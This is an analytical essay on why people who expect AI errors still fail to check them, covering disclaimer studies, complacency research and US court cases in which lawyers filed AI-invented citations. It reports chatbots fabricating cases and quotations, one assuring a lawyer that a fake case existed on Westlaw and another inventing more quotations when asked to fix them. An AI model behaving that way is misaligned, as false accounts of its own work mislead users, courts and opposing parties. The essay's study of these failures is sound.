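Companies may have a commercial reason to avoid franker warnings. In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person doubt were less inclined to use the system in future, scoring 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 in the control group. The impersonal wording did not have this effect, but it also did less to prevent errors. In the flattery experiment, the franker banners made people less keen to come back, while the banner that only identified the chatbot as AI changed nothing.

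## Why people who expect errors still do not check

Most people already know the standing disclaimer's message, that AI can make mistakes. In May 2025, researchers from Google and the Ad Council, a nonprofit that makes public-service advertisements, surveyed a sample of 1,503 adults that matched the US population in age, income and other respects. They report in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* that 70% thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never did. Users and non-users were about equally aware that it made mistakes.

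People who called themselves very familiar with generative AI were more likely than those unfamiliar with it both to think it often made mistakes (2.6 times the odds) and to trust its results highly (2.3 times the odds). These are group averages, so they don't show that the same individuals held both views. Finding AI useful was linked to high trust far more strongly. People who found it very or extremely useful had 21 times the odds of trusting it highly, compared with people who didn't find it useful.

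The researchers also asked, in an open-ended question, whether people check the results. Of 890 usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes and 24% described checking rarely or never. Only 13% said they always check, but the true share may be higher because many others just wrote some form of "yes".

Some of those who didn't check used AI only for entertainment, or for tasks too small to matter. Others trusted it because it had usually been right, or because they believed it had access to the whole internet. One respondent had checked at first but had "become more trusting" with use. Several said checking would take up the time they were using AI to save, and one admitted to being lazy.

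People who do check may not catch much. Only a quarter of the answers mentioned comparing the output with another source. In 11%, people checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they already knew, so a plausible invented reference would not prompt them to check.

In a sample notice, respondents marked the familiar warning "AI can make mistakes" as helpful about 1.5 times as often as unhelpful, while the ratio for the direct instruction "Verify the results" was about four to one. The researchers recommend that companies avoid vague, repeated warnings and tell users that the models are improving, since respondents also liked being told that.

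Google has an interest in results showing that the public knows about errors and mostly checks for them, because it sells a chatbot and argued in the Munich case that users could verify its AI Overviews themselves. People also tend to overstate their good habits. In the medical experiment described in the previous section, participants reported using the linked sources about twice as often as they clicked on them. The 75% is therefore probably too high an estimate of how many people verify anything.

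### Who opened another source

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded people's behavior instead of relying on self-reports. Their 199 participants installed a browser extension that logged the pages they opened, then answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong in three of the six cases, and a button that opened a Google search.

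Of 199 people, 82 opened at least one ordinary website for every one of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 opened one for some questions but not others. People were not detectably more or less likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong. But in the statistical model, someone whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation above average had about a fifteenth of the average person's odds of opening an outside site. People were also somewhat more likely to look elsewhere when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

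Yazan and colleagues attribute this to prior trust, but they measured trust after the task. People who looked things up and caught the chatbot's errors may have trusted it less as a result. Both effects probably occurred, and the experiment can't separate them.

Opening ordinary websites did not make people more accurate, and the choice of questions explains much of this. The researchers picked questions on which sources disagree and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from the search results, so people who searched could easily find the same mistake again. Everyday facts are usually easier to look up, so the advice to "Check important info" may work better for them. Only 1% of the outside pages people visited came from links the chatbot supplied.

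When the researchers asked participants how they had decided what to trust, only 33 described checking every answer, although 82 had opened an outside site every time. Open questions can evidently undercount people who check, and the 13% in the Google survey may be too low for the same reason. But these participants probably checked more than they would have at home, because they knew the extension was recording them, had a search button in front of them and earned a small reward for accuracy.

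### More use without more trust

Distrust has not kept people away from AI. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* cites Ipsos polling in which the share of Americans who never use AI tools fell from 26% in November 2025 to 17% in April 2026. It also cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 46% of people who had seen AI summaries in search results said they didn't trust them.

The pattern is clearer among programmers, because one survey covers both their use of AI tools and their trust in them. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46%.

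None of this proves that people overrely on AI. A programmer who distrusts a piece of code and tests it before using it is behaving well. But in Gillespie and colleagues' 47-country survey for the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), about two thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. That is more troubling, though the answer could mean they did so once or every day.

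### How a fault becomes expected

People judge a product partly by what they expected of it. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested this with an assistant that looked for meeting requests in emails and was right only half the time. Before people used it, the researchers prepared some of them for its imperfections, for example with a gauge that showed its accuracy. This raised acceptance significantly, although the assistant itself was no better.

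The researchers wanted to help designers set honest expectations, but telling people that a tool is right half the time also makes its errors easier to accept. A standing disclaimer might have the same effect, so that a user who finds an invented quotation thinks "they did say so" and carries on. This is a guess, because the disclaimer experiments in the previous section did not measure how people reacted when they later caught an error. "AI can make mistakes" also gives people much less to base their expectations on than an accuracy gauge does. And a person can accept a faulty assistant and still check everything it does.

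The word "hallucination" may also make errors seem normal. In *ChatGPT is Bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) object that the word suggests a system that usually perceives the world correctly and sometimes misperceives it. They argue that a language model produces true and false sentences by the same process, without regard for truth, which is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt meant by "bullshit". On their view, a model that invents a court case is working normally. Kalai and colleagues' incentive account gives this objection some support, since it traces many errors to how developers score models. But a familiar word also helps people ask about the fault, and there is little evidence that a harsher word would make them check more.

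Executives have given similar warnings in person. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the company's podcast in June 2025 that it was interesting how much people trust ChatGPT, because AI hallucinates and should be a technology that people don't trust that much. Sundar Pichai of Google told the BBC that November that people should not "blindly trust" what AI tools tell them. This is good advice, but it also makes it harder for customers to say they were surprised when the product invents something.

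### Why users did not leave

An influential finding in psychology suggests that chatbots' errors would have driven people to stop using them by now. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, for example of how well business-school applicants would do as students, and paid them if the forecasts they chose were accurate. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

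Chatbots make worse errors than a forecast that is slightly off, yet by July 2025 about a tenth of the world's adults were using ChatGPT. Dietvorst's participants chose between two forecasts that took about the same effort to use, whereas someone who gives up a chatbot has to write the letter or read the documents themselves. Chatbot users can also correct the output. In a follow-up, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

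The participants also saw how each forecast turned out. Nobody tells chatbot users which answers were wrong, so many errors never count against the product. I think forewarning is a weaker explanation for continued use, since saved effort and unnoticed errors could explain it even if no chatbot had ever carried a disclaimer.

Some people did react as Dietvorst would predict. In the Google survey, one respondent who had received nonexistent references now checks every result. Seeing errors led people like this to check more rather than use the tool less. Others have presumably stopped using chatbots, so studies that recruit regular users will miss them.

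### When skipping a check makes sense

Checking has a cost, so the sensible amount of checking is not always "everything". A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of the check.

In an invented example, 5% of answers are wrong, a check takes 3 minutes and finds 90% of errors, and an undetected error wastes 10 minutes. Checking an answer then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.45 minutes, or 27 seconds. That is less than the 3 minutes the check takes, so it is sensible to skip it. With the other numbers unchanged, checking becomes worthwhile once an undetected error would waste more than about 67 minutes.

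"Check important info" is a rough version of this rule. It means checking when L is large, but it leaves out p. Some respondents to the Google survey asked for that number, wanting to know how often AI is wrong and on which subjects.

The formula also shows why people who know little about a subject may check least. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay credited to its author and three AI tools, Stein argues that many users can't tell what a good answer would look like or recognize an error. For them d is small, so checking does little good however large the loss. They would do better to ask someone for whom d is high.

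The user's own loss from an error (L) may be much smaller than the total harm, as when a false accusation like the one against Walters hurts someone outside the conversation. The user may then skip a check that would be well worth making if the harm to others were counted.

Users also learn something about p when they check an answer, a benefit the formula omits. That alone can make it worthwhile to check a trivial answer occasionally.

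### Fewer errors, fewer checks

Suppose the company improves its chatbot and the user responds by checking less. If s is the share of answers the user checks, and the user can't tell in advance which are wrong, the share of answers that are wrong and go uncaught is p × (1 − s × d). The invented numbers below compare two versions of the chatbot, with d still at 0.9 and each check taking 3 minutes.

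| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 20% | 6% |
| Answers the user checks | 80% | 5% |
| Wrong answers that get through | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| Checking time per 100 answers | 240 minutes | 15 minutes |

The company has removed 70% of the errors, and slightly more of them get through than before.

Whether this is a bad outcome depends on who the errors harm. If they harm only the user, the user is better off, with about as many errors as before and nearly four hours less checking per hundred answers. But if the user is writing reports for other people, those readers gain nothing from the better model, because the reports contain about as many errors as before and only the user saves time.

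The user is also likely to misjudge the new version. Each check has a 5.4% chance of turning up an error, so someone who checks five out of a hundred answers has about a 76% chance of finding no errors, even though about six of the hundred are wrong. A user who then concludes that the chatbot is nearly perfect will underestimate p and check even less.

Real users do not check at random. Those who check the important answers will do better than the table suggests, but checking the odd-looking ones may work less well if the remaining errors are plausible.

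### Automation complacency

Pilots and plant operators faced this problem long before chatbots. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a reliable machine too little and so miss its failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied it with a simulated flight task. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines, and they had to step in when the system missed a fault. They caught far fewer of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. When monitoring the system was their only task, they did equally well either way.

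Both results are relevant to chatbots. A steady, low error rate gives users few reminders to stay alert, and people usually use a chatbot because they have other things to do. Stein adds that better reliability can make the problem worse because users come to think checking is unnecessary, an effect some researchers call "learned carelessness".

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected to much of this research because operators who check a reliable gauge as often as they should will still miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers must therefore work out how often operators ought to check and show that they check less often. Almost no one who complains about careless chatbot users has done this, though the formula above gives a way to start.

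### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task, as with a calculator, but keep thinking about the problem. The AI's output in surrender "supersedes rather than supports" the user's judgment, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026).

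Three experiments used puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the tempting wrong answer on a random half of the puzzles.

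People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time.

That last figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People consulted the chatbot on only about 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong. Assuming it had no effect on the others, the fall on the puzzles where they consulted it was roughly 27 points, which is still large.

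These people were not obviously being foolish. They earned nothing for a right answer, and an ordinary chatbot would probably have solved most of the puzzles, so both L and p were small as far as they knew. Shaw and Nave themselves call surrender "not inherently irrational".

In the third experiment, which had 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right.

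| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected, when people consulted it | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Pay and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, so much of the deference was a response to low stakes and missing information. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of pay from that of feedback. Some deference remained even with both. If everyone who consulted the chatbot had also solved the puzzle separately, and had been as good at it as people without the chatbot, they would have rejected at least 64% of its wrong answers, but they rejected 42%. Part of that gap may arise because weaker puzzle-solvers consult the chatbot more, and the rest could fairly be called surrender.

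The experiments show that people often take bad advice from a source that is usually good, as they might with a knowledgeable colleague. Explaining this doesn't require the broader theory presented by Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both researchers work, that AI is a third mode of thought, as influential as intuition and deliberation.

### First use and long use

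All three experiments measured a short encounter with a chatbot. The argument about acclimatization concerns what happens over months, and a comparison of users with non-users won't show that on its own. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose splitting a tool's effect at a given time into two parts:

τ = δ + Δ

The total effect, τ, compares people who have had the tool all along with people who have never had it. The immediate effect, δ, compares first-time users with people who have never had it. The remainder, Δ, compares long-term users with first-time users at the same date. Wang and Baiocchi call Δ the habituation effect, but they use the word more broadly than psychologists do, since Δ covers every effect of repeated use, including greater skill with the tool.

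In another invented example, suppose that after six months people without a chatbot get 70 of 100 tasks right, people who have just received one get 82, and people who have had one throughout get 76. Then δ is +12, Δ is −6 and τ is +6. A trial that compared only the long-term users with the people who had no chatbot would show a gain of 6, but not that half of the original benefit had gone. δ could also be negative and Δ positive, if a tool confuses people at first and they learn to use it well.

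The skilling effect is a separate measure that compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it. If the long-term users got only 66 tasks right on the day the chatbot was unavailable, the effect would be −4, which would suggest they had lost some skill.

Few researchers design trials that can measure these things. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. They propose a design for future trials in which different groups start and stop using the tool at different times. The proposal includes no data on chatbots, and its formal version assumes a tool that gives one recommendation and doesn't change during the trial. Single-session tests of disclaimers can at best estimate a warning's δ, so they can't test the claim that warnings fade, which is about its Δ.

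Even if Δ were negative, the cause would still be unknown. Performance can decline because people come to accept whatever the tool recommends, or because they tire of it and ignore good recommendations. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviewing people to find out which. A chatbot user could tire of the warning and grow too trusting of the answers at the same time.

### Telling economy from dulled vigilance

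A user who skips checks for good reasons and one who has stopped paying attention will leave the same record of unchecked answers. They should differ in how they respond to change, because the first user will check more when an error would do more harm, when checking becomes easier, or when the chatbot gets worse.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether people skip checking to save effort. They rejected more wrong answers when they had pay and feedback, which fits that explanation. But in Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit made it harder for people to think for themselves, and they neither consulted the chatbot more nor followed its wrong answers more often. Saving effort, rather than carelessness, could explain why some people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment never looked elsewhere. Each of the six questions carried the same small reward and took about the same effort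 to look up, so someone who couldn't tell which answers were wrong had little reason to check one and not another.

People who skip a check to save time should remember that the answer is unchecked, so their confidence is another test of why they skip it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's confidence in their answers by 11.7 points, from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100, while their average accuracy rose by only about 5 points. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot. This looks more like dulled vigilance than a choice to save time, though without feedback they had no easy way to discover that this chatbot was worse than the ones they knew.

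A better experiment would compare long-term users with newcomers on the same tasks, then make the chatbot less accurate, tell both groups its new error rate and pay them well for catching errors. If the long-term users began checking as much as the newcomers, they had probably skipped checks before because checking didn't seem worth the effort. If they still checked less, and were no better at judging which answers needed checking, habit would be the more likely explanation. No one seems to have run this experiment with a chatbot. The closest real-world equivalent is work such as citing cases in court, where an error can have serious consequences and a lawyer can check a citation in a minute or two.

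## Lawyers who file invented cases despite the sanctions

American lawyers had to check their citations long before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a paper in federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports it or that there is a serious argument for changing the law. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that lawyers must at least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they cite. Opposing lawyers and the judge can look up the same cases, so a lawyer who cites an invented one is more likely to be caught than most chatbot users are. Courts have punished lawyers for citing invented cases since 2023, but lawyers continue to do it.

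### Mata v. Avianca

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel describes a suit by Roberto Mata, who said that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York. The airline asked a federal court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

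Steven Schwartz, who had about 30 years' experience in state courts, did the research. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, and he had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family. He assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and it produced a general argument without any cases. He then typed requests such as "provide case law in support" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT invented cases to match. (Naboulsi later measured the same pattern, in which asking for sources greatly increased fabrication.)

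Six of the decisions he cited did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese, whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight. Another cites itself as precedent. Castel called the legal analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish", but the fake decisions had real judges' names, docket numbers and citations in the usual form.

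Schwartz looked for the full text of *Varghese*, couldn't find it, and didn't tell the court. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing under penalty of perjury after reading it for style and grammar. When Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't locate most of the cases, neither man withdrew anything. Castel couldn't find them either and ordered copies. LoDuca gained a week by saying he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away, and then filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

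Schwartz said in his defense that it had never occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case. He had also asked it whether *Varghese* was real and received the reply that the case was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. In May 2023 he cited this reply as a reason he had been misled, but in June he told the court that it had confirmed his growing suspicion of ChatGPT. Castel rejected the claim of ignorance because Schwartz had read the airline's objection and knew that the court had been unable to find the case.

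The two lawyers and their firm shared a $5,000 penalty and had to write to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. Castel found that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing without any inquiry, but most of his findings concern what the lawyers did after the first filing. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem in March. Other lawyers could learn from this to check that their cases are real, or only to confess quickly when they are not.

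### Heavier penalties

In February 2026 the same court ruled against a client because of its lawyer's citations. Flycatcher, a toy company, had sued a group of sellers over trademarks, and Steven Feldman represented one of them, Affable Avenue. Judge Failla recounts in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* that in June 2025 Feldman filed a motion to dismiss that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist.

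Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed Feldman a list of the errors two days later and asked him to tell the court. Feldman asked MacMull to check his corrected draft, then falsely claimed that he had already told the court. When ordered to explain himself, he wrote to Failla about the libraries of Ashurbanipal and contrasted his conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata*. He supported the contrast with a quotation that he attributed to *Mata* but that came from an article on a law firm's website. In August, two weeks before his sanctions hearing, he filed a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case, although he had correctly cited the case he meant in an earlier letter.

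Feldman testified that he had no Westlaw subscription and had not had time to use the free one at a bar association library. He said he had found cases through Google and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, which he thought had introduced the errors. Failla didn't believe this and concluded that AI had invented the cases, but either way Feldman had not read them. Failla found that he had known of the risk when he wrote the first brief. She entered default judgment against Affable and let MacMull apply to recover his fees from Feldman.

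The Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* holds the record for monetary sanctions. Joanne Couvrette sued her two brothers for control of the family winery. Her lawyer, Stephen Brigandi of San Diego, was working for free, according to a summary of the court record by Vaquill, a legal-technology vendor. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that three briefs contained invented cases and quotations. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke dismissed her claims in December 2025. The ABA Journal quotes him as saying that she and her lawyers had not been "adequately forthcoming, candid or apologetic".

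Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) reports a $15,500 penalty on Brigandi and a later award of $94,704.38 in costs and fees, for a total of $110,204.38. Most of the money therefore compensates the other side for its expenses and is not a fine. The local lawyer who had sponsored Brigandi took no meaningful part in the case, so the court ordered him to pay 15% of the costs and fees, about $14,200. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) describes the penalty as a $110,000 fine on one lawyer, and other reports give $109,700, but neither is quite right.

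In the third case, *Brooks v. Lowes*, a lawyer named Wilkins represented the plaintiff in a Louisiana personal-injury suit and had Claude draft a motion to keep out evidence. A law clerk found invented quotations in the draft, which gave Wilkins a more specific warning than any disclaimer could. He asked Claude to correct the errors. "Instead, Claude just made up more stuff", the judge wrote in an order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy. Wilkins filed the second version without reading it.

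Judge Jerry Edwards found seven quotations in Wilkins's filing that were false or misrepresented the decisions cited, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). He praised Wilkins's candor, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of the motion. Wilkins seems to have treated the invented quotations as a drafting fault, like a misspelling, that the chatbot could fix. That is closer to acclimatization than anything in *Mata*, where Schwartz claimed not to know that fabrication was possible.

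### Large firms, government lawyers and judges

Feldman and Schwartz both lacked full access to a good database, but better-equipped lawyers have made the same mistake. Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street firm, apologized to a federal judge in April 2026 for about three dozen errors. Some were invented passages attributed to real cases, and the firm called others clerical, according to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins, defending Anthropic in a copyright suit in 2025, used Anthropic's chatbot to format a reference to a real journal article and got a false title and false authors.

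Government lawyers have lost their jobs over AI fabrications in court filings. In March 2026, a federal prosecutor in North Carolina with thirty years' experience announced his resignation in court after filing a brief with invented quotations (National Law Review, 2026). Two lawyers for the city of New Orleans resigned over a motion that cited nine invented cases (ABA Journal, *2 government attorneys resign over use of fake AI citations*, 2026).

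Judges have also issued rulings that contained AI errors. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a decision after a lawyer pointed out false quotations in it. The same month Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that named people who were not parties to the case. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published in October, Neals blamed an intern's use of ChatGPT, and Wingate blamed a law clerk's use of Perplexity, an AI search engine. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Matthewman (2026), himself a judge, writes in *Judges On AI* that discovering such an error in one's own order would make for "a very bad day indeed".

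### What the database counts

Most figures on the subject come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a list of court decisions that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has been compiling since April 2023. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, a choice he calls a judgment call. He leaves out accusations on which no court has ruled. Readers send him cases, so coverage depends partly on where his readers are.

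Press reports and papers supply the first three totals below. The last comes from Vaquill (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | 1,174 | |
| 14 May | 1,434 | 5.4 |
| 5 September | 2,022 | 5.2 |
| 10 October | 2,184 | 4.6 |

The total number of listed cases rose by 86% in six and a half months, but the daily rate of new cases has been flat or slightly falling since March. This supports Charlotin's statement that the problem has reached a plateau. Because the list never drops old cases, the total grows whenever new ones arrive, even if they aren't arriving any faster.

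The daily rate still doesn't show when lawyers made the errors. Feldman filed his first brief on 20 June 2025, and Failla ruled more than seven months later, on 5 February 2026. Someone then had to find the ruling and add it to the list. A case added this month may therefore concern a brief written last year, before the penalties that have since made news. The daily rate can also change without any change in lawyers' behavior, if courts become more careful about publishing such rulings or Charlotin works through a backlog.

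This delay may explain a conflict with newer figures. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports research in which the worldwide number of court cases with AI errors fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. If the research counts cases by when they were decided, Charlotin could still have added about five a day, some of them from earlier quarters. But counts for the latest quarters tend to be too low at first because some cases haven't been found yet, so the fall may not hold once those cases are added.

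### Whether the sanctions have failed

When the *Mata* story broke, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison expected it to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, as Charlotin's list grew, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. The American figures collected by Langham (2026) seem to support his later view.

| Year of case | US cases | With a monetary sanction | With a disciplinary referral |
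|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | | |
| 2024 | 37 | | |
| 2025 | 524 | 97 (19%) | 59 (11%) |
| 2026, to late July | 668 | 58 (9%) | 21 (3%) |

It would be easy to conclude that publicity and penalties don't work. But most of the people in these cases are not lawyers. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis by the company LawDistrict in which 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves. In Britain, Lee, in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, traced 38 decisions, of which 21 involved people without a lawyer and 10 involved lawyers. Someone fighting an eviction alone may never have heard of *Mata* and has no license to lose. (The Blaze News headline about "thousands of lawyers" is therefore wrong on its own figures, since the article gives about 1,800 cases worldwide.)

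That explains only part of the growth. Stanford CIS (2025) filtered an earlier download of the list for American lawyers and their staff and found 114 cases. Legal Reader reports 574 US cases for the first half of 2026. If 40% of them involved lawyers, that is about 230 cases.

Use of AI has grown too. In the American Bar Association's technology survey, the share of respondents whose offices used AI rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. Recorded cases grew at a similar rate, from 11 to 37. But between 2024 and 2025 recorded cases rose fourteenfold, while the share of offices using AI could at most have risen from 30% to 100%, a little more than triple. Other causes must have contributed, such as heavier use by each lawyer, more use by people without lawyers, more careless use or better detection.

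Detection has probably improved, because judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for. If nobody noticed an invented case in a 2023 brief, that brief isn't on Charlotin's list. The number of recorded cases is the number of AI-assisted filings, times the share that contain an invention, times the share of those that a court catches and Charlotin records. The count could therefore have grown as it did in 2025 even while lawyers became more careful, if AI-assisted filings or the share caught and recorded rose enough.

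| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with an invented case | 2% | 1% |
| Filings with an invented case | 400 | 1,000 |
| Share caught and recorded | 10% | 55% |
| Recorded cases | 40 | 550 |

In this example, the share of filings with an invented case has halved, perhaps because of the sanctions, yet the list shows almost fourteen times as many such filings. Other numbers would produce the same list even if lawyers had not improved or had become more careless.

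No published study seems to supply the first row of the table or to measure deterrence directly. Such a study is feasible because software can look up citations. A researcher could draw a random sample of briefs from every quarter since 2021 and count the citations that match no real case. The quarters before ChatGPT's release would show how often lawyers got citations wrong without it. The result would be an error rate per brief, regardless of who wrote the brief or whether anyone complained.

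Sanctions clearly haven't stopped lawyers from filing invented cases, including some of the lawyers they were aimed at. Feldman reoffended while awaiting a sanctions hearing. In the bankruptcy case *In re Jackson Hospital & Clinic*, a lawyer at one of the largest American firms lost a motion that misrepresented its authorities, then asked the court to reconsider in a filing with even more hallucinated citations. But the claim that sanctions have failed is unproven for now, because these cases make the news for being extreme, while lawyers who began checking their citations after hearing about *Mata* leave no record.

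### Why a known risk does not lead to checking

Some lawyers still say they did not know the risk. John Walker, a Louisiana lawyer, told a federal judge in February 2026 that he was new to AI tools and had not appreciated that ChatGPT might invent citations, according to Law360's *Louisiana Atty Takes Responsibility For AI Usage Snafu* (2026). He may well have been telling the truth, but a lawyer facing sanctions for bad faith has a strong reason to plead ignorance, so such statements are weak evidence of what the profession knows. In May, Edwards ruled in Wilkins's case that ignorance of the risks was "no longer an excuse".

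Lawyers who did know often cite a lack of time. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reports that a lawyer in a suit over federal layoffs used Claude because of "tight time constraints". Another, with forty years' experience, asked Microsoft's Copilot for supporting cases while hurrying to finish a motion over a weekend. Deadlines make AI more attractive but leave less time to check its output.

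Checking also takes longer than the minute or two needed to look up whether a case exists. LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors and found that 53% were citations to nonexistent cases, 26% misrepresented real ones and 20% were false quotations. A lawyer can find the last two kinds of error only by reading the decision. Reading all 60 cases in a brief like Feldman's could take days, and a lawyer who used AI to save that time may not want to spend it on checking.

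The expected fine is small by comparison. Suppose a lawyer thinks that one draft in twenty contains an invention and that one invention in four will lead to a $1,000 fine. Skipping the check then costs an average of $12.50 per draft, or about two and a half minutes' work at $300 an hour. If the loss were $100,000, as in Oregon, the same odds would justify about four hours of checking. Recorded sanctions total a little over $1.15 million, according to Legal Reader. That is about $1,000 for each US case on the list by mid-2026, and nearly a tenth of the money comes from *Couvrette*. For most lawyers, the embarrassment, the angry client and the risk to their job are far worse than the fine, but they do little to deter someone who doesn't expect to get caught.

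Criminologists such as Daniel Nagin have found that people respond more to the likelihood of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment. If this applies to lawyers, a high chance of a modest penalty will deter them more than a few spectacular penalties. In Langham's figures, the share of recorded US cases with a monetary sanction fell from 19% to 9%. The share may have fallen because more of the later cases involved people without lawyers, whom courts tend to treat gently, or because courts had yet to decide some sanctions.

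In every case described at length here except the Oregon one, the lawyer also used AI for a second pass. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether a case it had supplied was real, Feldman used three rounds of AI review, and Wilkins asked Claude to correct its own quotations. Each could then feel he had done something about the risk, so a second pass is more dangerous than no check at all if it replaces reading the cases.

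Repeated checks help a lot when they fail independently. If each of three reviewers misses a fifth of the errors, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% get past all three. But if they all miss the same errors, a fifth still get through. A chatbot that answers from the same patterns that produced an invented case is likely to accept that case again. If asked to correct a quotation without the text of the decision, it can only write another plausible one. The check has to draw on the decision itself. A program that looks up each citation in a database of real cases does this, even if it uses AI.

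A human reviewer can fail in the same way. LoDuca signed because he trusted a colleague of more than twenty-five years, and the local lawyer in Oregon left the work to Brigandi. In both cases, two lawyers were responsible for the brief, and neither had read the cases it cited.

### What courts have tried

Many judges now require a declaration. Some of the New York local rules collected by Greenberg Traurig (2025) require filers to disclose their use of generative AI and certify that they have reviewed and verified what it drafted. Florida's court rules now require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited" (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026).

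For lawyers, a certificate adds little to Rule 11, which already treats a signature as a promise of reasonable inquiry. LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that his filing was true without opening any of the cases it cited. A form that accompanies every brief may end up ignored, like the disclaimer under a chatbot's text box. A certificate might do more for people representing themselves, some of whom would learn from it that AI invents cases. It also makes punishment easier, since a filer who has certified each citation can't easily plead ignorance.

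Judges have reason to check a brief more closely when it is labeled as AI-assisted, as long as few briefs carry the label. As more lawyers use AI for some of their work, most filings will carry it, and it will do little to help judges decide which ones to check. Honest lawyers may also fear that the label will make the judge suspicious, and careless ones may leave it off.

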